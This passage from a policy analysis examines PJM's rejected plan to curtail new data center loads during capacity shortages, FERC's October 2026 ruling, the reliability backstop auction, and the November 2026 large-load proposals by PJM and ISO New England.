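| Rebuilt plants that had retired by 10 April 2026 | A plant running past its retirement date under a federal emergency order or a reliability contract |
| New commitments by customers to cut their demand | Capacity restored after a failed test |

The new capacity could be anywhere in PJM. Its owner would have to offer it in PJM's auctions for ten years and accept whatever price they set. PJM could still curtail a data center until its power plant was running. But if the plant later broke down during an emergency, the data center would keep its exemption and only the plant would face penalties. Other customers would share the risk of a breakdown, as they do with any plant on the grid.

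PJM argued that the plan matched the promise technology companies made in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge to bring their own energy. By August the signatories included 38 data center companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pledge is voluntary, and PJM's plan would have added a consequence for breaking it.

### When PJM would have cut power

The July summary sets out the procedure:

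1. For each year, PJM would compare its capacity shortage with the total demand of new large loads that had no new capacity. The smaller number would be the most it could curtail under the plan.
2. It would divide that amount among local utilities according to how much uncovered new load each one served.
3. In an emergency, PJM would first interrupt customers on non-firm transmission service. If reserves were still too low, or important lines were at risk of overloading, it would tell utilities how many megawatts to cut.
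4. The utilities would have ten minutes to complete the cut. Data centers could switch to backup generators where their permits allowed it.
5. Only then would PJM call on customers who are paid to reduce their demand in emergencies. Forced blackouts would remain the last resort.

If PJM were 6,000 MW short and had 8,000 MW of uncovered new load, it could curtail up to 6,000 MW of that load, and a utility serving 400 MW of it would be responsible for 300 MW of the curtailment. If PJM had only 2,000 MW of uncovered new load, it could curtail all of it but would have to make up the other 4,000 MW another way.

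Data centers would receive a credit only for cuts that took place, at half the rate PJM uses in its most serious emergencies. The customers who benefited from the cuts would pay for the credit. Households might therefore have compensated data centers for a shortage that data centers had helped to cause.

### How the reliability backstop fitted in

PJM had filed its Reliability Backstop Procurement (RBP) two weeks earlier, on 31 July. The RBP was a one-time auction for new generation with contracts of up to 15 years, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM's regular auctions commit a plant for one year at a time, which gives lenders little assurance about projects that may take several years to build.

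The target was the 6,831 MW shortfall from the July auction, far below the roughly 60,000 MW that the National Law Review had given. PJM would reduce the target to account for new supply already under contract and some other arrangements, including agreements by large loads to use less power. The average price could reach $555 per megawatt-day, according to the investment newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026). That is almost exactly the price at which the July auction would have cleared without its $325 cap. At $555, the full 6,831 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, before subtracting any revenue the plants earned for PJM in other markets.

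PJM would credit the new capacity to the areas where large loads were growing. The credit would work like capacity that a data center had brought itself, so the more capacity PJM bought, the less load it could curtail under IRAS. Either plan could take effect without the other.

The backstop also depended on the states to make sure that data centers, rather than their suppliers' other customers, paid for the new capacity. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM acknowledged this when it filed the plan.

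### Who wanted the curtailment plan

Much of the plan's political support came from the January principles of the White House and the governors of PJM states. OPSI, the organization of the region's state commissions, had also backed an earlier version of the plan. PJM said its members overwhelmingly supported the registry.

Data center developers had fought a similar idea in 2025. PJM wrote in August that data center representatives and others wanted it to settle the rules before they finalized contracts for new generation. That request for certainty doesn't mean that they supported compulsory cuts.

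PJM's independent market monitor had sought a stricter approach, filing a complaint that asked FERC to confirm that PJM could refuse to connect loads it could not serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint in March 2026, saying it was addressing the issues in other cases and expected PJM to file both a backstop and a connect-and-manage plan, RTO Insider reported.

### The ruling of 9 October

FERC accepted the 50 MW definition and the registry, which took effect on 12 October. It rejected IRAS, the BYONC rules and the change to the capacity auctions. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected these parts because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

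On jurisdiction, Gayed quotes FERC as writing that several provisions of PJM's plan "appear to place obligations directly on eligible new large loads", most of which are retail customers. FERC also objected that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". FERC had promised in June to leave retail service to the states.

PJM had tried to avoid this objection. In its filing, it proposed to give each utility only a number of megawatts to cut and let the utility choose which customers to cut under a state-approved plan. But PJM would have calculated that number from the demand of particular data centers, and it said in its July summary that specific customers would be subject to the service based on registry data. A state that wanted to spare one of those data centers would have had to cut another customer instead. FERC therefore had good reason to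 doubt that states could choose freely.

PJM also pointed out that FERC had approved a similar interruptible service in SPP. The likely difference is that a transmission customer in SPP requests the service to connect a load sooner, while PJM would have applied its version to every new large load without new capacity, whether or not anyone requested it.

The discrimination concern is harder to assess. The Federal Power Act prohibits undue discrimination, so a grid operator must show a relevant difference between customers it treats differently. PJM argued that new large loads were a separate class because they were causing the shortage and could avoid curtailment by bringing capacity. This argument is reasonable for the class as a whole but weak for data centers opening close to the cutoff date. A 300 MW data center that opened in May 2027 would have kept full service, while an identical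 one that opened in July could have lost power first.

State authority seems to have mattered more in the decision than discrimination. *Strike Two* (2026), from the gas industry news site Marcellus Drilling News, describes it as the main reason for the rejection. It is also the harder problem to fix, because PJM can't give itself authority over retail customers, whereas it could answer a discrimination concern by changing the cutoff date or offering more evidence.

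FERC was able to keep the registry partly because PJM had agreed in advance that FERC could remove or change individual parts of the filing. FERC generally can't rewrite a section 205 proposal without the applicant's consent. PJM had also told FERC that the change to the capacity auctions depended on the BYONC rules. If FERC had accepted the auction change without those rules or the curtailment plan, PJM would have served new data centers on the same terms as everyone else while buying no capacity for them, which would have made the shortage worse.

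### Who gained from the decision

Data center companies avoided compulsory cuts. But those that wanted settled rules before paying for new power plants now have to wait longer.

Owners of existing plants also benefited. Under PJM's rules, a data center that bought power from an existing plant would still have faced curtailment, which made such contracts less attractive. Gayed lists existing generators first among the winners and cites a positive assessment by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies.

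Gayed, who thinks FERC was right, argues that private contracts can bring new supply without a mandate. He cites an agreement that Google and the power producer Constellation announced on 6 October, three days before the ruling. Constellation will invest more than $4.3 billion to get another 890 MW from 11 nuclear units, and Google will buy that output for 20 years. PJM's rejected rules would have counted these upgrades as new capacity.

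The deal shows a large technology company will pay for new supply, but it is weak evidence that PJM can do without a rule. The 890 MW of new supply is about an eighth of the shortfall in the July auction, and Constellation does not expect to deliver all of it until the end of 2032. Google also agreed to buy 2,700 MW from Constellation's existing plants, which makes up three-quarters of the package and adds nothing to the region's supply. Few smaller developers could finance a similar deal.

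The market monitor's concern is unresolved. PJM cannot refuse to connect a large load on the grounds that the region is short of power plants, and it cannot cut power to that load before other customers unless the load's operator has chosen interruptible service.

The ruling left the issue largely to the states, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). States can write their own rules on which customers lose power first, and the registry will help them identify the relevant data centers. Virginia's regulators had already announced workshops on the subject, according to PJM's filing.

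State rules will be hard to coordinate, though, because the shortage is regional. If Virginia cut power to its data centers first, customers in Ohio would also benefit, while Ohio's data centers could keep running. Each state therefore has some reason to wait for the others. Texas had an easier task when it gave its grid operator more authority over large loads, because most of the state has its own grid and one legislature could set the rules.

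### What the ruling means for the June orders

In June, FERC asked grid operators how they would secure enough generation for large loads. PJM's curtailment plan was one of the most direct answers it received. The plan would have protected other customers during a shortage and given data centers a reason to pay for new plants, though it would not have built any itself. FERC declined to approve it out of respect for state authority, the same position that had won the commission broad support in June.

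The decision was consistent with FERC's December 2025 order on co-location in PJM, which, as Mondaq noted, affirmed the states' "exclusive authority" over the terms of retail sales. The decision was also closer to Commissioner Lindsay See's emphasis on the legal limits of FERC's power than to Commissioner David LaCerte's readiness to play "jurisdictional hardball".

The same objection applies less to FERC's own proposals for flexible loads, because they are optional and the customer buying the transmission service would agree to the limits.

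Other grid operators will have to account for the ruling. ISO-NE's plan for new large loads closely resembles PJM's, but according to Runge and Czepiel, its curtailment rules would follow SPP's service for transmission customers. ISO-NE's plan therefore has a better chance of approval than PJM's did, provided the rules apply to the supplier that buys transmission and not directly to the data center. NYISO's idea of making large loads responsible for a shortage they help cause could raise the same question.

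PJM can submit a new curtailment plan. Howland reported that PJM's next major proposal, in November, was for joint studies of large loads and power plants. Parties had until 9 November to ask FERC to reconsider the October ruling, and it is unclear whether any did.

### A smaller and later backstop

On 29 September, one day before PJM planned to start taking offers, FERC accepted the backstop proposal but suspended it for five months, until 28 February 2027. Ben Duwve, an energy lawyer, writes that FERC ordered a hearing on written evidence about three issues: who pays, what transmission owners owe if they leave PJM, and how much collateral power suppliers must post. FERC encouraged PJM to avoid the hearing by filing a revised plan. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* that FERC's chair spoke of a "mess" at PJM.

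PJM filed its revision on 29 October, with changes to the cost allocation, the collateral and the rules for suppliers that leave. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026), PJM will recalculate the shortfall before the auction, which it now aims to start on 1 March 2027, five months later than planned. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such a filing, so its decision would be due around the end of December.

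Jefferies analysts estimated that PJM might buy as little as 630 MW in the auction, less than a tenth of the original target, because utilities had lowered their forecasts for large loads (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the $555 price, that would cost roughly $130 million a year instead of $1.4 billion.

If the new forecasts are right, PJM's shortage is much less severe than the July auction suggested, and both of its plans were designed for demand that may not arrive on time. But utilities may also have lowered their forecasts because a high one could now leave them with a larger share of the bill. If the forecasts are now too low, PJM will buy too little capacity, and it will have no approved way to make the data centers missing from those forecasts cut their use before other customers do.

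## The grid operators' proposals of November 2026 and their reception

The extended deadline for answering the June orders was 16 November. Five of the six grid operators had submitted tariff reforms by 19 November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). PJM proposed to rebuild how it studies both power plants and large loads. Howland reported that other operators concentrated on flexible loads, cost disclosure and rules about bringing new capacity.

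Operators had little reason to defend their old tariffs. Commissioner David LaCerte had warned that FERC could impose its own rules if a defense failed. In a June presentation, NEPOOL, the association of New England's electricity market participants, wrote that operators who filed their own changes would have a "first wielder of the pen" advantage.

FERC's June order brought NYISO's filing forward by only about a month, although it covered more subjects than the rules NYISO was already planning. Earlier in 2026, NYISO had planned to put new large load rules to a committee vote in November and file them in December, according to JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process*. FERC's action probably made more difference in New England, where the grid operator had little reason to hurry. In May, ISO New England knew of only two large loads in formal study, with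 a combined demand of at most 285 MW.

### The proposals by category

RMI explains that FERC had excused PJM from the co-location category and SPP from two other categories because they already had rules or a separate case. For MISO, SPP and NYISO, the table shows existing rules and the plans they described in July. Their final filings may differ.

| FERC's category | PJM | ISO-NE | MISO, SPP, CAISO and NYISO |
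|---|---|---|---|
| Studies of large loads | One-year study, from late 2027 | 90 days in most cases, from June 2027 | SPP excused. NYISO outlined a 90-day screening and a 90-day study |
| Cost shifting and disclosure | States can see the upgrade costs that large loads cause | Covered in the filing | All four had to respond |
| Co-location and behind-the-meter generation | Excused because of its separate case | No netting of on-site generation | All four had to respond |
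| Services for flexible loads | New services, including an interim one | Interim and non-firm services, with cuts when power is expensive | SPP planned a service for loads that respond to prices. NYISO outlined an interruptible service |
| Power plants near a large load | Part of the same one-year study | Covered in the filing | SPP excused. MISO planned a joint study of about 120 days for loads of 250 MW or more |

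CAISO had to respond in all five categories and had scheduled its filing for 16 November. SPP's new service is called Price Adaptive Load Service, according to NEPOOL.

### PJM's single study

A new power plant in PJM currently goes through PJM's queue, while local utilities and transmission owners handle most of the work for a new data center. PJM wants to study both together under a process it calls Fast Energization. PJM (2026) described the main steps on the day it filed the plan:

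1. Quick rounds of screening give power plant developers and large load customers early results for their projects.
2. Those who want to continue meet readiness and financial requirements, which are stricter than today's and apply earlier.
3. PJM studies the remaining plants and loads together and identifies the upgrades they need.
4. States get access to the cost of the upgrades that data centers cause, so that they can bill the data centers for them.

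Large loads could also choose new transmission services, including an interim service while upgrades are under construction. PJM's announcement did not include the deposit amounts. The amounts matter because a developer with several competing sites may be willing to lose a small deposit on each.

A joint study can avoid unnecessary construction, but it also makes projects depend on each other. Suppose PJM studies a 600 MW gas plant and a 500 MW data center in the same area, and finds that the plant would relieve a line that the data center would otherwise overload, so the line doesn't need an upgrade. If the plant's developer then withdraws, PJM must restudy the line, and the data center may face a new bill or a delay.

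Developers often withdraw projects. They have withdrawn about a third of the capacity in PJM's 2025 program to speed up selected power plants. PJM's early screening should help if weak projects leave before the main study begins, and larger deposits would make early withdrawals more likely.

PJM expects the new process to take one year instead of two. However, Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fast Energization* (2026) reports that the process won't start until late 2027 and that the first projects won't finish until 2029. The one-year figure may therefore leave out some steps.

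Saving a year would still help power plants, since the median US plant completed in 2025 had entered the queue about five years earlier. But PJM's shortage begins in June 2027, and PJM has said that a new gas turbine plant needs at least four years. A developer who waited for a 2029 study result before ordering turbines might not open the plant until about 2033.

Glen Thomas, who heads a trade group for power producers in the region, wrote in June that more than 55 GW of plants had finished their studies and cleared PJM's queue, and that another 220 GW had just entered review (Thomas 2026, *In PJM, power developers are ready to build*). His members want to sell power to data centers, so he has an interest in describing them as ready. Planners would also count much of that capacity at less than its full output. Even so, 55 GW is about eight times the shortfall in PJM's July auction.

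Thomas wrote that these developers need data center contracts and transmission lines, neither of which a faster study provides. PJM's curtailment plan would have given data centers a reason to sign contracts with new plants, but FERC rejected that part of the plan in October.

The benefit for data centers is less certain. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for a large load study, and PJM proposed a process at least four times as long. SPP allows 90 days to study a load and its generation together, and MISO planned to take about 120. PJM can reply that it would be studying hundreds of power plants at the same time, and that it told FERC in 2025 that stability studies alone take about six months. But it needs to explain why a data center that brings no power plant should wait a year.

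PJM's plan would help states more with costs than with speed. PJM acknowledged that it handles transmission service for large loads through several processes, which makes the total cost hard for states to see. Putting the costs in one place would address a complaint that state regulators have made since before the June orders, but it would not let Maryland charge a data center in Virginia. PJM's announcement also does not mention the guaranteed minimum payments that FERC had suggested, which PJM's transmission owners would have to file.

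### New England's proposal

ISO-NE filed three days early, on 13 November, together with NEPOOL and the committee representing the region's transmission owners. It proposed tariff changes under section 205 in all five categories, according to ISO-NE's *Large Loads Integration Key Project*.

ISO New England's (ISO-NE) application process would start on 1 June 2027. A developer would pay a non-refundable $50,000 fee and a $150,000 study deposit, according to Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026). SPP charges a $10,000 fee and a $100,000 deposit. ISO-NE would finish the study in 90 days unless it had to simulate very fast electrical events or study several projects as a group.

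ISO-NE adopted FERC's suggested 50 MW threshold but lowered the voltage threshold from 69 kV to 60 kV. This change includes customers who connect to 69 kV lines, whom FERC's wording would have excluded.

Large loads would have three services to choose from:

- **Firm service** requires that the transmission owners complete all network upgrades and that the customer has designated new capacity for the load.
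- **Interim service** lets a load connect before then. It lasts up to seven years, or longer if the upgrades take longer.
- **Non-firm contract demand service** is for loads that can accept interruptions.

Under interim and non-firm service, ISO-NE would cut some or all of a data center's power use when the local price rose above $250 per megawatt-hour, even if the data center offered to pay more. According to ISO-NE, prices in the region currently exceed that level in about 1 percent of hours.

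One percent of a year is about 88 hours. If ISO-NE cut all power to a 300 MW data center during those hours, the data center would lose about 26,000 megawatt-hours, or 1 percent of its annual use. This is one of the curtailment levels in the study by Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University.

However, the regional average could mislead a developer. The rule uses the local price, so a data center on a congested part of the grid might lose power more often. New data centers would also add demand, which could push prices over the limit in more hours. Many of those hours would probably fall close together, such as during a long cold spell. Batteries would then run down quickly, and the data center would need backup generators or a way to move its computing elsewhere.

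Other customers would get some protection in return. ISO-NE would exclude loads on interim and non-firm service when calculating how much capacity the region must buy. It would also not let large loads subtract behind-the-meter generation from their demand, so a 300 MW data center with a 200 MW plant on site would count as 300 MW, not 100 MW.

FERC ruled against PJM's curtailment plan in October and may also object to ISO-NE's condition on firm service. ISO-NE has a stronger legal position than PJM had because it wrote its rule into transmission service. But a large load in New England could not get firm service without new capacity, so a data center might face interruptions that its owner doesn't want even after its upgrades are complete. Opponents could argue that the condition is essentially the same as PJM's rejected plan.

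FERC may also have to judge the requirement before seeing the details. ISO-NE plans to file rules in 2027 on what counts as new capacity, after more discussions with its members. A developer who applies in June could have a finished study by September and still not know which power plants would qualify. The delay may do little harm at first because few large loads have asked to connect.

### Rules for staying connected

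PJM and MISO have also proposed separate rules for how data centers behave once they are running. PJM (2026) announced its proposal on 8 September, after the July incident in which data centers in northern Virginia suddenly disconnected from the grid. The proposal would require data centers and cryptocurrency mines to stay connected during disturbances within set limits.

MISO's proposal covers similar disturbances and also limits how fast these loads can raise or lower their demand in normal operation. It includes exemptions to protect existing and nearly complete contracts, Utility Dive reported.

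The Data Center Coalition could repeat at FERC the jurisdictional objection it made to similar rules in Texas, and the October ruling gives that objection some support. PJM and MISO can reduce the risk that it succeeds by placing the obligation on the utility or other customer that buys transmission service. They also have a stronger case for FERC's jurisdiction than PJM had for its curtailment plan, because a sudden loss of demand affects the interstate grid within seconds.

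### Reactions by early December

The sharpest criticism of PJM's plan came from large corporate power buyers. John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association called it a "mega queue" that would slow both new power plants and customer connections (Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*), although in August his association had supported PJM's request for more time.

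Miller's warning about customer connections is plausible. Local utilities in PJM set their own timetables for large loads, and a data center near a strong part of the grid may now get its study results in less than a year. Moving that project into a regional process could delay it. The warning about power plants is harder to accept, because PJM expects its plan to halve the time their studies take. It could still prove right if withdrawals force PJM to repeat studies.

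Marcellus Drilling News, which covers the gas industry, was more favorable, though it had reservations, mainly about the late start. It expects a faster queue to help gas drillers, pipeline companies and landowners, because most new plants proposed in the region would burn gas.

At the end of November, Allsup reported that developers face a landscape "more fractured than ever." For example, if FERC approved both PJM's and ISO-NE's proposals, a developer with a 300 MW project could apply in New England in June 2027 and have a study by September, but would have to bring new capacity or accept interruptions. In PJM, the same developer might have to wait until 2029 for a study. After October's ruling, though, PJM could not make the project accept cuts before other customers just because it had brought no new capacity.

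Six published sets of rules would replace terms that often differed from one utility to the next, so "more fractured than ever" may be too strong for the long term. Developers who must choose a site in 2026 or 2027 are in a worse position, because the old rules will probably change and they can't yet rely on the new ones. Those who hoped for the single national process that Energy Secretary Chris Wright had proposed have good reason to be disappointed.

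In New England, utilities and market participants supported the proposal before the filing, through the transmission owners' committee and NEPOOL. Their support lowers the risk of a dispute with the transmission owners over who may file which rates, though every member may not have agreed.

The main groups representing state regulators and consumer advocates do not appear to have responded publicly to the November proposals by early December, when their formal comments were not yet due. Judging by their earlier requests, regulators are likely to welcome PJM's cost disclosure. Advocates will probably object that, even with disclosure, everyone would still pay for expensive upgrades through their rates.

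### The Senate's energy bill

Congress could change some of these rules before FERC finishes. By 25 November the Senate had passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a broad bill to speed up energy infrastructure. Vincent writes that some of its provisions could also change the economics of data centers and their negotiations with utilities.

These provisions cover several matters also before FERC, including ratepayer protection, transmission pricing, behind-the-meter power and connecting data centers to the grid. Others cover data centers' role in wholesale markets and aid for nearby communities.

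The transmission pricing provisions could affect households most, because FERC left most upgrade costs in shared rates. Congress can tell FERC how to divide transmission costs, and it can move the boundary between federal and state authority that FERC relied on when it rejected PJM's curtailment plan. It could also override a rule like ISO-NE's ban on netting by changing how behind-the-meter power is treated.

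The bill still needs the House's approval and the president's signature. It will lapse if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so grid operators can't base their plans on it yet.

### What happens next at FERC

Answers in the PJM and New York cases are due on 16 December. PJM asked FERC to allow 60 days, until mid-January, for comments on its filing. It had already spent five months preparing, but said it wanted to keep working with its members during the comment period and might still improve or add to the proposal.

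| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 December 2026 | Answers due in the PJM and New York cases |
| About 15 January 2027 | End of the comment period PJM requested |
| About 16 March 2027 | PJM's requested date for a decision, 120 days after filing |
| 1 June 2027 | ISO-NE's proposed start for large load applications |
| Late 2027 | Planned start of PJM's new study process |
| 2029 | First projects finish PJM's process |

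PJM asked FERC for a 120-day review, twice the usual 60 days. A 60-day review of ISO-NE's proposal would end in mid-January. If FERC's staff find a filing incomplete, they can ask for more information, and the applicant's answer usually restarts the review period.

FERC can accept a proposal, with or without further conditions, or reject it. It can also suspend the new terms for up to five months while it examines them, as it did with PJM's emergency auction. If it rejects a proposal, the old tariff stays in force, but the June case against that tariff remains open. FERC could then make a final finding that the tariff is unlawful and write the replacement itself.

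FERC will find it difficult to approve only part of PJM's plan, because the same study covers power plants and large loads. If FERC accepted the new process for plants but objected to the one for data centers, PJM might have to redesign both. ISO-NE's application rules and study deadlines would be easier to separate from its requirement to bring new capacity.

Losing parties have 30 days to ask FERC to reconsider and can then go to a federal appeals court. An appeal doesn't automatically stop the new rules from taking effect, but lenders may hesitate to finance a project whose connection terms a court could overturn.

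Under PJM's schedule, some companies may also have to offer new power plants before they know which study process will apply to them. PJM hopes to start its emergency auction for new capacity on 1 March 2027, about two weeks before the date it requested for a decision on Fast Energization.
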